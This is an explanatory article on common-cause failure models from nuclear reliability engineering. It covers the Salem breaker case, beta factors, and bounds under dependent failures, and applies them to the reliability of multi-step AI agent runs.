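# Common-cause failure models from reliability engineering and multi-step AI tasks

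## Shared causes of failure in machines and in AI runs

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more parts of a system fail directly from one shared cause. For example, contaminated fuel can stop every emergency generator at a power station. If a calibration procedure contains a wrong figure, every valve that technicians set by it will open at the wrong pressure. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often systems fail and why, have modelled such failures since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear power plants.

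Common-cause failure models are also relevant to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task on its own, picking an action, receiving the result and then picking the next action, often many times. If the agent has misunderstood the task, many of those actions will be wrong for the same reason. A second try may repeat the misunderstanding, and another agent that reviews the work may share it.

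### A run as a chain of steps

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in an online shop's software after a user complains that the monthly sales summary leaves out orders placed late on the last day of the month. In 20 actions, the agent searches the code, opens some files, reproduces the fault, settles on a cause, edits the code, runs the tests, corrects its edit and hands in the result. Each tool call or decision that someone could judge right or wrong is a step. The whole sequence, from reading the complaint to handing in the fix, is a run. Much of the literature on agents uses the term "trajectory" instead.

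If one wrong step is enough to spoil the fix, the run is a series system, which works only if every part does, like a string of old fairy lights that goes dark when one bulb burns out. In a redundant set, several parts do the same job, so the system survives the failure of some of them.

To estimate how reliable either arrangement is, an engineer starts from the marginal failure probability, *p*: how often a part fails overall, whatever the other parts do. If the agent gets 5% of its steps wrong, counted over a great many runs, *p* is 0.05. That average leaves open whether the wrong steps lie scattered across all the runs or bunched in a few, so the engineer also needs an assumption about how failures fall together. The usual one is independence. Two failures are independent if learning of one leaves the chance of the other unchanged. The reliability engineer Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*,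 writes E₁ and E₂ for the failures of items 1 and 2, and independence then means

P(E₁ and E₂) = P(E₁) × P(E₂).

Independent successes multiply in the same way, which gives the product rule for a series system of *n* parts:

P(run succeeds) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If errors are independent and any error fails the run, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish about 36% of its 20-step runs (0.95²⁰). To finish 90% of them, it would have to get about 99.5% of its steps right.

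The multiplication is correct if the steps fail independently, but that assumption is doubtful. An error in step 9 of the bug fix is good reason to worry about step 10, because the same agent took both steps with the same understanding of the problem. Parts that fail together more often than they would by chance show positive dependence, and P(E₁ and E₂) is then greater than the product of the separate probabilities. Rausand considers positive dependence the usual case in risk analysis. Negative dependence also exists, as when a machine that heats its neighbour breaks down and the neighbour becomes less likely to fail. The product rule also assumes that the agent never notices and undoes a mistake, which real agents sometimes do, so a run is only roughly a series system.

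### Two breakers at Salem

A well-documented case of positive dependence comes from Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Its reactor had two trip breakers, which are switches on the line that powers the mechanisms holding up the control rods. When a breaker opens, the mechanisms lose power, the rods drop into the core and the reactor shuts down. The breakers were wired in series, so opening either one was enough, which made them redundant for reliability purposes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later analysed what happened to them in *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

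On 22 February 1983, during startup, the water level in the steam generators fell too low and the protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Investigators then concentrated on the reasons for the manual shutdown and missed the double failure. Three days later both breakers stuck again, and the operators took 25 seconds to step in. According to NRC's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983), a closer look at a computer printout revealed the first double failure only on 26 February.

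Each breaker has a small device, the undervoltage trip attachment, that must release a latch when the signal arrives, and the latches had stuck. The NRC staff considered dust, nicked surfaces and too-frequent use, and concluded that the main cause was excessive wear, which poor lubrication and improper maintenance had sped up. The plant had had no preventive maintenance programme for these breakers since they were installed. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication in 1974, after a breaker stuck at another plant. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued on the day of the second Salem failure, reprinted that advice and named five plants, including Salem, where the same attachment had failed before. Each time only one of the two breakers had stuck, so the reactor had still tripped. This redundancy made the weakness that both breakers shared look less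 serious than it was.

Engineers divide a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. NRC's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) defines a coupling factor as a characteristic of a group that makes its members susceptible to the same cause. At Salem the root cause was wear in a badly lubricated latch. The coupling factors were the two attachments' identical design and their shared lack of maintenance. The attempted remedy also coupled them, because in January 1983, after a breaker stuck at Unit 2, workers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on all the Unit 1 breakers without following Westinghouse's latest recommendations.

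The manual control worked because it also energised a part outside the group, the shunt trip. This second device in each breaker opens it by a different mechanism. According to NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*, the regulator then required Westinghouse plants to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well.

The NRC event analysis also shows how far assuming independence can mislead. Its model put the ordinary chance that one breaker train fails at 0.0015, and the chance that the other fails *given* that failure at 0.19, so the chance that both fail is about 0.00028. If the analysts had assumed independence and squared 0.0015, they would have got roughly 0.000002, which is more than a hundred times lower. Nearly all of the estimated risk that both breakers would fail therefore came from what they had in common. The 0.0015 and 0.19 are modelling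 inputs, not counts of stuck breakers.

### Common causes and cascades

Parts can also fail together in a cascade, where the failure of one part causes the failure of another. Rausand describes a part that fails and shifts its load to its neighbours, which then fail and pass the load further. He notes that this is commonly called the domino effect. The definition of common-cause failure that he takes from Smith and Watson (1980) explicitly excludes cascades by requiring the failures to be "first-in-line".

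Both kinds can occur in the bug fix. Suppose the agent mistypes a file name in its notes at step 6, opens the wrong file at step 9 because of the note, and edits that file at step 12. This is a cascade, and correcting the note would prevent the errors at steps 9 and 12. With a common cause, correcting one bad step doesn't fix the others, because the cause produces each error directly.

A misread goal behaves more like a common cause than the start of a cascade, though the case is borderline. Reading the complaint is itself a step, so one could say that everything after it cascades from step 1. But the misreading lasts the whole run and spoils each later step directly, so repairing step 9 alone would not have saved step 10. Failures can share a cause even when the steps come one after another. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a room that has become too humid. The humidity threatens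 all of them, yet a long time may pass between one detector's failure and the next.

### Why the nuclear industry built the models

Reactor safety relies heavily on redundancy. If failures are independent, each spare pump or generator multiplies the estimated chance of disaster by its own small chance of failing, and the estimate soon becomes tiny. But if a shared cause can disable all the spares at once, adding more of them can't reduce the chance of disaster below the chance of that happening. The NRC warned that shared causes can be a major source of failure in highly redundant systems, and listed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident among the events that involved them.

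The Atomic Energy Commission also had a political motive, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The Commission hoped to reassure people by showing how improbable a reactor accident was, but for most of the 1960s engineers lacked both the data and an accepted method for doing so. By 1971 NASA and the aircraft makers had developed fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to combinations of smaller failures, and engineers could apply them to reactors. The resulting study, published in 1975, drew such harsh criticism that the Commission disavowed its executive summary. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the study nevertheless contained the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures. The beta factor, the share of a part's failures whose cause affects the whole group, also dates from 1975.

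A year later, Rubel (1976), an engineer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote in *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle* that reliability analysis took the random, independent failure of a single component as its building block. He called this view of real failures simplistic but enormously useful, partly because designers had followed the theory and worked to keep redundant parts physically separate. With fewer independent failures left, dependent ones had become a relatively important source of the remaining trouble. Dependent failures may likewise become relatively more important in AI agents as careless slips grow rarer.

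Common-cause failures are also too rare for any one plant, or even most countries, to estimate their frequency from their own records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 events from plants in several countries, or about one per century for each group of similar components. In 173 of them, every component in the group failed. Human actions in design or operation were the dominant causes of these complete failures, ahead of manufacturing faults. On this evidence, the typical shared cause is more like a mistaken instruction than an earthquake, which makes the comparison with AI agents more plausible.

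### What counts as a component

In a power plant nobody has to ask what the components are. In AI work three different things can play the part.

The components may be the steps within one run, which form a series system. They may also be repeated attempts, meaning separate runs at the same task. For example, the shop's developers could have the agent try the fix five times and keep a version that works. These attempts form a redundant set as long as somebody can recognise a working version. The components may also be several agents or models, which form a redundant set if three models vote on the cause of the bug or one agent reviews another's fix, but a series system if one agent diagnoses the bug, another edits the code and a third writes the release.

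The engineering models give different answers for each reading, and two components are enough to see why. Let each fail 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them fails is

P(E₁ or E₂) = P(E₁) + P(E₂) − P(E₁ and E₂).

If two components each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time and at least one fails 9.75% of the time. If a single shared cause accounts for all the failures, the components always fail together, 5% of the time. The shared cause therefore lowers the chance of a spoiled run in a two-step chain from 9.75% to 5%, but it makes two attempts, or two agents doing the same job, twenty times as likely to fail together. This comparison holds each component's failure rate, *p*, fixed and changes only how often the failures coincide. A new shared cause on top of the existing failures would raise *p* and make both arrangements less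 reliable.

Industry definitions of common-cause failure suit some ways of applying the term to AI runs better than others, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that none has won general acceptance after almost five decades. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 defines it in terms of separate channels in a multiple-channel system, which describes attempts and voting models well but hardly describes successive steps. NASA's definition requires only that more than one component fail from a shared cause during the mission, so it fits the steps of a run if the run is treated as the mission.

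Coupling factors are easy to find under all three readings. Rausand and Lundteigen tell analysts to look for whatever components have in common, such as design, software, procedures or environment. The steps of one run share a model and an understanding of the task. Repeated attempts usually share the model, the instructions and the tools. Agents built on different models share less, though they may still work from the same ambiguous complaint. The closest equivalent in a nuclear plant is probably redundant digital control equipment. Chatri and colleagues list ten common-cause events for such equipment, five of which disabled the whole group. Across all component types, about 8% of common-cause events did so. Ten events are far too few to establish a rate, but the figure is consistent with the suspicion that copies of the same software tend to fail together.

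Two shared causes are common in agents' work. The first is misreading the goal. The agent might take the complaint to mean that late orders belong in the *next* month's summary, then search, edit and test competently toward the wrong goal. The second is lacking a skill. If the fault lies in a time zone conversion, which the agent cannot reason about reliably, it might misdiagnose the bug, write a test with the same error and accept a fix that does not work. A fresh attempt may read the complaint correctly, but it is much less likely to make up for a missing skill, and a different model may lack that skill too.

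## How dependence changes the reliability of a chain of steps

Multiplying step success rates gives the right answer for any chain, however strongly its steps depend on one another, as long as the rates are the right ones. Each factor must be the chance that a step succeeds *given that every earlier step succeeded*. Write Sₜ for the event that step *t* is right, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

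P(every step right) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ and … and Sₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule of probability. It needs no assumption about dependence because it only applies the definition of conditional probability repeatedly. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write each factor as one minus a hazard rate, a term from survival analysis that here means the chance that a step fails given that no earlier step has failed.

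The only error in the product rule (1 − *p*)ⁿ is that it uses marginal rates in place of these conditional ones. In the bug fix, the marginal failure rate of step 10 covers every run, including those in which the agent misread the complaint at the start and was bound to get step 10 wrong. The chain rule uses the failure rate among only those runs that had no failure through step 9, and few of those contain a misreading.

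Suppose that 5% of runs begin with a misreading that spoils all 20 steps, and that the agent makes no other mistakes. Then 95% of runs succeed, because the hazard is zero once the first step is right. Every step has a marginal failure probability of 0.05, so the product rule would give a success rate of 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Cascades distort the marginal rates in another way. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of going wrong if every earlier step was right, and after the first error every later step is wrong too. The chain rule gives a success rate of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Because errors carry forward, the marginal failure rate climbs from 5% at step 1 to 9.75% at step 2 and 64% at step 20. A developer who counted errors across many runs would find that 39% of all steps were wrong. Multiplying the 20 marginal success rates would give a success rate of about 0.002%, far below the true 36%.

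To estimate hazards from recorded runs, one should find the first wrong step in each run and ignore the errors after it. This leaves less data for later steps because, as Lin and colleagues point out, only runs that are still error-free provide information about the next hazard. With a hazard of 5% at each step, about 377 of 1,000 runs are still error-free when the agent reaches step 20.

Lin and colleagues also work out how far the marginal rate of a step can stray from the conditional one. Let *pₖ* be the marginal failure probability of step *k*, let *R* be the chance that all earlier steps were right, and let *ρ* be the correlation between step *k* being right and the run being clean up to that point. Then

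P(Sₖ | clean so far) − P(Sₖ) = *ρ* × √(*pₖ*(1 − *pₖ*)) × √((1 − *R*)/*R*).

The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer. It is 0.33 when 90% of runs are still clean and 1.33 when 36% are, so the same correlation produces a gap four times as large late in the run. The product rule is therefore least trustworthy on long tasks.

Lin and colleagues found some direct evidence of the effect in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. Both models they tested showed a positive correlation of this kind, and multiplying the marginal rates understated the chance of a clean run at every length beyond a few steps. When they chained questions without a game environment, only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. The correlation seems stronger where later steps use the results of earlier actions, which fits cascades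 at least as well as it fits a common cause.

The analysis so far concerns the chance that *no* step is wrong, so it leaves out runs that succeed because the agent undoes a mistake. One can include these runs by labelling a step "right" whenever the run could still succeed after it. The chain rule then gives the task's exact success rate, but nobody can assign these labels from the step alone, because they depend on what the agent could still do afterwards.

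### Multiplying an agent's stated confidence

Developers who lack error counts sometimes ask the agent how confident it is at each step and multiply the answers. The product can be wrong even if the agent is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 80% of the steps where it reports 80% confidence, and likewise for every other confidence level.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose two steps depend on the same toss of a fair coin. Both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. The agent reports 50% confidence in each step and is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, yet the run succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the agent is just as well calibrated and the product is still 25%, but no run succeeds.

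If each step is more likely to succeed when the earlier steps have succeeded, multiplying the steps' true marginal success rates underestimates the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Overconfidence is a separate problem that often has the opposite effect. So when the product of an agent's stated confidences is far too high, positive dependence cannot explain the error, and the developer should examine the confidence reports.

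### The limits under any dependence

The coin's two outcomes, 0 and one half, are the most extreme that two steps at 50% allow. Similar limits exist for any chain, and Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives them in two moves. First, every run in which all steps are right is also a run in which the weakest step is right, so the chain can't be more reliable than its weakest step. Second, the share of runs with at least one wrong step is largest when the failures never overlap, and in that case it equals the sum of the failure probabilities. Hence

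max(0, 1 − (*p*₁ + … + *pₙ*)) ≤ P(every step right) ≤ min(1 − *p*₁, …, 1 − *pₙ*).

If four steps in a chain each succeed 75% of the time, those rates alone show only that the chain's reliability is between 0% and 75%. The chain succeeds 75% of the time if all four steps fail on the same quarter of the runs. It never succeeds if each step fails on a different quarter, because every run then contains exactly one error. If the steps fail independently, the chain succeeds 0.75⁴, or about 31.6%, of the time.

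| Chain | Floor | Product rule | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps at 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |
| 20 steps at 0.95 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 |
| 20 steps at 0.995 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.995 |

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, note that the floor on a chain's reliability is zero whenever the average reliability of its *m* parts is 1 − 1/*m* or less. Twenty steps at 95% are exactly at that threshold. For twenty steps at 99.5%, the worst possible dependence lowers the chain's reliability by less than half a percentage point compared with the product rule. Independence is therefore close to the most pessimistic assumption for a chain of very reliable steps, and an engineer who uses it can overstate the chain's reliability only slightly.

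Conditional guarantees on each step give a stronger guarantee for the whole chain than marginal ones. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two. With a marginal guarantee that each of 20 steps fails at most 5% of the time overall, the guaranteed reliability of the chain is 0. With a conditional guarantee that each step fails at most 5% of the time on runs with no earlier failure, it is 36%, by the chain rule. Standard calibration methods give only the marginal guarantee.

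### When the product rule is a floor

For two steps, positive dependence always makes the chain more reliable than the product rule predicts, and the proof takes a few lines. Let X₁ be 1 if step 1 is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define X₂ in the same way for step 2. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For variables that are only ever 0 or 1, the average of X₁X₂ is the probability that both steps are right, so

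Cov(X₁, X₂) = P(both right) − P(S₁) × P(S₂).

If the covariance is positive, both steps are right more often than the product rule predicts. Now replace each X by 1 − X, which is 1 when the step is *wrong*. The two changes of sign cancel and the covariance stays the same:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = P(both wrong) − *p*₁ × *p*₂.

So in a two-step chain, the probability that both steps succeed and the probability that both fail exceed their product-rule values by the same amount.

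Longer chains need a stronger condition than positive covariance between steps. Esary, Proschan and Walkup supplied one in a 1966 report for Boeing, *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, and the general theory appeared the next year in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*. The steps in a run are *associated* if the covariance is zero or more for every pair of scores that never go down when a wrong step becomes right. Examples of such scores are the number of right steps and whether the first three steps are all right.

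The result for chains then follows quickly. Take "step 1 is right" as one score and "steps 2 to *n* are all right" as the other. Their covariance is not negative, so the chance that all *n* steps are right is at least P(S₁) times the chance that steps 2 to *n* are right. Repeating the argument on the remaining steps gives

P(all right) ≥ P(S₁) × P(S₂) × … × P(Sₙ), and likewise P(all wrong) ≥ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*.

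Esary and colleagues proved two facts that make it possible to recognise association without checking every possible pair of scores. Independent variables are associated, and so are any quantities that never fall when those variables rise. Suppose each step's success depends on a few independent factors: whether the agent read the goal correctly, whether it has the necessary skill, and whether it avoids a careless slip at that step. If each factor can only help, the steps are associated, and the product rule gives a lower bound on the probability that they all succeed.

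They also studied devices that break down, return to service and break down again, which resembles an agent that goes wrong and then recovers. Their result for a device observed at regular intervals applies to the agent's steps if the chance that the next step is right depends only on whether the current one is right. The steps are then associated when the probability of staying right and the probability of staying wrong add up to at least 1. An agent that follows a right step with another right one 95% of the time, and a wrong step with another wrong one 50% of the time, meets this condition with a sum of 1.45.

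Association fails when something that helps one step harms another. An agent with a fixed limit on how much text it can use might use most of it to diagnose the bug and have too little left to test the fix. Tests would then be worse when diagnoses were better, and the product rule could overstate the chain's reliability.

*STK3405*, a set of University of Oslo lecture slides by Huseby and Dahl, gives reliability bounds for any system of associated parts in which repairing a part never makes the system worse. A chain is at least as reliable as it would be if its steps were independent, and at most as reliable as its weakest step, so a chain of four steps at 0.75 has a reliability between 0.316 and 0.75. A redundant set is at least as reliable as its best part, and at most as reliable as it would be if its parts were independent, so four parts at 0.75 that do the same job have a reliability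 between 0.75 and 0.996.

### Why one correlation has opposite effects

Li gives an example with a correlation taken from real model outputs in a two-stage pipeline for detecting network intrusions. A language model first classifies a piece of traffic and then, if it is an attack, identifies the variant. Each stage returns a shortlist of labels and fails if the true label is missing from it. Across six open models and two datasets, the correlation between failures at the two stages averaged 0.298. Li ran further tests and traced this correlation to inputs that are hard at both stages.

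Let each stage fail 5% of the time. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) = 0.0025 + 0.298 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.0167,

and the chance that at least one fails is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0167 ≈ 0.083.

In 10,000 runs, each of the two stages fails 500 times, whatever the correlation. If the stages are independent, about 25 runs contain both failures, so the 1,000 failures spoil about 975 runs. With the measured correlation, about 167 runs contain both, so the same 1,000 failures spoil only about 833. The chain fails less often because more of the mistakes occur in runs that another mistake has already spoiled.

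A redundant pair fails only when both parts fail in the same run. The correlation lowers the chain's failure rate by 15%, from 0.0975 to 0.083, but makes the redundant pair 6.7 times as likely to fail, at 0.0167 instead of 0.0025. Both rates change by about 0.014, which is small relative to the chain's failure rate but large relative to the low joint failure rate that was the reason for having a spare. Li did not build a redundant version of the pipeline, so the comparison for the pair is calculated from the measured correlation.

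PTC's *Product Rule*, a guide for reliability practitioners, points out that if two parts always fail together, the pair is exactly as reliable as one part alone, whether they are arranged in series or in parallel.

A measured correlation can also be an artefact of how the steps are defined. In an earlier version of Li's pipeline, the second stage had to name an attack technique, and in all 20,958 samples that Li audited, the technique was another name for the category from the first stage. Both stages therefore gave the same answer, which pushed the measured correlation close to 1. Dividing an agent's log into very fine steps could have the same effect if several steps record a single decision.

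### Three or more steps

With three steps, positive correlation between every pair no longer guarantees that the chain succeeds more often than the product rule predicts. Li proves this with two hypothetical systems. In both, each of the three steps fails half the time, and each pair fails together in 27% of runs, compared with 25% under independence. Every pair therefore has a correlation of 0.08. The systems differ only in how often a run has zero, one, two or three failed steps.

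| Steps that fail in a run | Independent steps | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 27% | 4% |
| One | 37.5% | 0% | 69% |
| Two | 37.5% | 69% | 0% |
| Three | 12.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Chance that the chain fails | 87.5% | 73% | 96% |

Systems A and B have the same error rates for each step and each pair of steps, but they differ in how many runs finish without an error. System A's errors are concentrated in fewer runs, so more of its runs are error-free than if errors were independent, while System B has single errors spread over most of its runs, so fewer are.

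The steps in System B are not associated. Steps 2 and 3 are both right in 27% of runs, but all three steps are right in only 4%. Success at steps 2 and 3 therefore lowers the chance of success at step 1 from 50% to about 15%. An agent might behave like this if it had the budget to do two steps properly but rarely all three. A misread goal would not produce this pattern, because it makes all the steps worse together.

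Li shows that a three-step chain with these single and pairwise failure rates can have any failure probability from 0.73 to 0.96, and the two systems are at the two ends of that range. Li also shows that narrowing the range requires knowing how often all three steps fail together, and that more data on pairs would not help.

Pairwise data can still improve the floor. The obvious method, adding up the failure probabilities and subtracting the overlap of every pair, is wrong for three or more steps because it subtracts too much. If three steps always fail together with probability *p*, it gives 3*p* − 3*p*, a failure rate of zero. Li's valid alternative subtracts only enough overlaps to link all the steps without forming a loop, and in a chain the neighbouring pairs will do:

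P(chain fails) ≤ (*p*₁ + … + *pₙ*) − (*q*₁₂ + *q*₂₃ + … + *q*₍ₙ₋₁₎ₙ),

where *q*₁₂ is the chance that steps 1 and 2 both fail, and so on. To see why this works, go along the chain and count the newly spoiled runs at each step. A run in which the previous step also failed is not new, so step *k* adds at most *pₖ* minus its overlap with step *k* − 1.

Suppose each step of the 20-step bug fix fails 5% of the time, and each pair of neighbouring steps fails together with probability 0.0167, as Li's two stages do. The upper bound on the chain's probability of failure then falls from 1.00 to 1.00 − 19 × 0.0167, or about 0.68. The guaranteed reliability rises from 0 to about 32%, which is not far below the 36% given by the product rule and doesn't require the steps to be independent.

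In practice, overlaps must be estimated from samples, and a cautious estimate stays at zero until the sample contains a joint failure. If the true rate of joint failures is 0.0167 per run, it takes about 180 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

### A floor from measured joint outcomes

Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this idea by finding the lowest reliability consistent with all the available measurements. They use linear programming, a standard method for minimising a quantity subject to linear constraints.

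With four parts there are 16 possible patterns of right and wrong. Their probabilities are unknown, but they must add up to 1, and each measurement restricts them further. For instance, if parts 1 and 3 were both right in 60% of cases, the probabilities of the patterns in which both are right must add up to 0.60. The program searches the combinations of probabilities that satisfy these constraints and returns the one in which all four parts are right least often. Since the true probabilities are among the candidates, the true reliability can't be lower than this minimum. To allow for sampling error, the method replaces each measured rate with an interval wide enough that, with 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true rates.

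One test of this method used 717 missions, which were short retail and finance tasks that four copies of one model each attempted. The success rates of the four individual copies and the joint success rates of the six pairs gave a certified lower bound of 0.2455 on the rate at which all four copies were right. Adding the joint success rates of the four groups of three raised the bound to 0.4116. The observed rate was 0.5328.

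Most of the remaining shortfall comes from sampling error. If the measured rates had been exact, the single and pairwise rates would have confined the answer to between 0.508 and 0.557, and the triple rates to between 0.527 and 0.534. In this dataset, the triple rates therefore determine the dependence almost completely, and a larger sample would raise the lower bound considerably.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer a direct count of successful runs and reserve the linear program for systems that nobody has run from end to end. Here, all four copies had attempted the same missions, so one could count how often all four were right, and the usual confidence limit on that count gives a floor of about 0.50. Li found a similar result in the intrusion pipeline. With a large enough sample, counting spoiled runs directly gave a bound 13.7% tighter than adding up the stages' failure budgets, while a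 certificate built from separate measurements of the stages and their overlap was only 0.6% tighter on average.

Agents present two further obstacles. The four copies worked side by side, whereas each step in a real chain receives what the earlier steps produced. The number of patterns also doubles with every added part. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the program to systems of at most eight parts, but a 20-step run has more than a million patterns, so an engineer would first have to group the steps of a long run into a few stages.

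### When more data makes a bound worse

A more familiar approach is to choose a formula for the dependence, fit it to the data and report the reliability it implies, minus a margin for sampling error, as a lower bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the formula overstates reliability, the chance that this bound lies below the true reliability shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

The reason is that the floor contains two errors. More data shrinks the margin for sampling error, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, but doesn't reduce the error from choosing the wrong formula. With little data, the margin may happen to be wide enough to cover the formula error, but as the sample grows, the margin narrows around the wrong number.

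In one example, three parts each succeed 60% of the time, and any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. The Gaussian one-factor model, which is common in reliability work, attributes dependence to one hidden influence on all the parts. Fitted to these rates, it implies that all three parts succeed together 39.2% of the time. But another joint distribution with the same single and pairwise rates has all three succeeding only 33.0% of the time, so testing the parts singly or in pairs cannot distinguish the two.

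They then drew 200 samples from that second distribution at each of four sample sizes and fitted the one-factor model to each sample. A 95% floor should be at or below the true value in about 190 of 200 trials. The one-factor model's floor was at or below it in 72 trials with 250 missions per sample, and in only 2 with 2,000 missions. When the samples came from the one-factor model itself, its floor was at or below the true value in 94% to 96% of trials at every sample size. The linear-programming floor was at or below the true value in every trial, whichever distribution the samples came from.

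The experiment used a distribution chosen to make the one-factor model fail, so we cannot infer from it how often the model gives misleading results in practice. An error in the pessimistic direction would also leave the floor valid, though lower than necessary. Still, the danger exists for any formula that summarizes the dependence among many steps with one or two numbers, such as the beta factor, which uses a single number for the whole group. Only records of how three or more steps fail together can expose this danger.

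## The beta-factor model, and what it gives for a 20-step run

Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, devised the beta-factor model in the mid-1970s. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, dates it to 1974, a year before the conference paper that engineers usually cite, and counts 19 later models that extend it. Rausand calls the original the most commonly used model of common-cause failure. It adds only one, easily understood parameter to an ordinary reliability calculation.

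### One number for the whole group

The model allows only two kinds of failure. Either a part fails alone, for reasons of its own, or a shared cause strikes and every part in the group fails. The beta factor, β, is the share of a part's failures that come from the shared cause. Engineers usually write *Q* for the probability that a part fails, and the model splits it in two:

chance that a shared cause disables the whole group = β*Q*

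chance that a given part fails alone = (1 − β)*Q*.

Fleming defined the split for failures per hour of operation, but the same split applies to the chance that a part fails when called on. Rausand also reads β as a conditional probability. When a test finds a failed part, β is the chance that a shared cause was responsible, which in this model means all the other parts have failed too.

A redundant pair fails if the shared cause strikes or if both parts happen to fail alone at the same time. The two chances are small enough to add:

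P(pair fails) ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)².

Suppose each of two pumps fails to start on 1% of demands, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. With *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared cause disables both pumps with probability 0.001. Each pump fails separately with probability 0.009, so both do with probability 0.009², or 0.000081. The total probability that both pumps fail is therefore about 0.00108. If all failures were independent, it would be 0.0001, about one-eleventh as high.

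A two-out-of-three set works as long as two of its three parts do. Engineers often arrange sensors this way, because one faulty reading can then neither trigger a shutdown nor prevent one. Three different pairs of sensors could fail by coincidence, so

P(set fails) ≈ β*Q* + 3((1 − β)*Q*)².

The same *Q* and β give 0.001 + 0.000243, or about 0.00124, against 0.0003 under independence. (The formula slightly overcounts the case in which all three sensors fail separately, but the error is less than 0.000002.)

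Adding spares helps very little once the shared cause dominates. If any one of three pumps is enough, the chance of losing all three is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.001001. It would be one in a million if the pumps failed independently. The third pump cuts the failure probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and adding more pumps cannot bring it below β*Q*.

A small shared cause reduces the benefit of redundancy most, in relative terms, when the parts are already very reliable. In a pair, the shared cause contributes about as much to the failure probability as coincidence does when β is roughly equal to *Q*. For pumps that fail 1% of the time, a β of 1% therefore doubles the pair's failure probability. For parts that fail 30% of the time, as an AI agent might on a hard task, β must reach about 19% before the two contributions are equal.

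### Estimating β from failure records

With good records, an engineer can estimate β by counting. Suppose the records for a type of paired pump contain 98 events in which one pump failed and one in which both did. That makes 100 pump failures, of which two had a shared cause, so β is 0.02. The engineer counts failed pumps rather than events because β is a share of a part's failures. Counting events would give one in 99, or about 0.01.

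The NRC keeps the best-known collection of such records, and Idaho National Laboratory derives the estimates from it. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives values based on failures from 2006 to 2020. A newer overview, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), includes the example of motor-driven pumps that fail to start. Both pumps of a pair failed in 1.07% of failure events. Each of these events counts as two pump failures, so β is about 2.1%.

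Shared failures are rare, so the laboratory starts from a prior, an initial estimate drawn from many kinds of equipment, and adjusts it as far as the records for one kind of equipment justify. Sometimes the records justify almost no adjustment. Ma and Kvarfordt found only five US plants with two or more turbine-driven pumps in the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators in an emergency. Over 15 years, these plants recorded no shared failure of the pumps and at most one independent failure in each category. The published figures for these pumps are therefore little more than the prior.

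Data on common-cause failures are getting scarcer as the plants improve. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in US plants from 1997 to 2001 (about 33 a year), but only 13 from 2017 to 2020 (about three a year). They warn that the present method may stop giving meaningful estimates. The next update, planned for 2026 with data from 2011 to 2025, will use a separate prior for each broad type of component. The choice of prior matters a lot when data are scarce. For strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, the type-specific prior is two to three times higher than the general one, while for pumps it is 40% to 70% lower.

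### Estimating β from a checklist

Engineers designing a new system have no failure records for it, so they can estimate β with a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions from the standard IEC 61508. According to Rausand, the questions include whether the redundant channels are physically separate, whether they use different technology, whether different people maintain them and how well those people know their job. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a value of β. β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers, the electronics that decide whether to shut a process down, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as shutdown valves.

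Govardhan Rao and colleagues explain that the standard allows one β for dangerous failures that automatic self-tests detect and another for those the tests miss. When a failure is detected, there may be time to repair the first channel or stop the process before the same cause disables the next channel.

A checklist scores defences against shared causes of failure, and its users have to trust that the scores correspond to failure rates. Rausand describes a similar method from the British nuclear industry, which computes β as a weighted sum of eight factors such as separation, safety culture and operator interaction. Shared failures are so rare that the weights are hard to confirm statistically, and nobody has shown that the factors' effects on β are additive.

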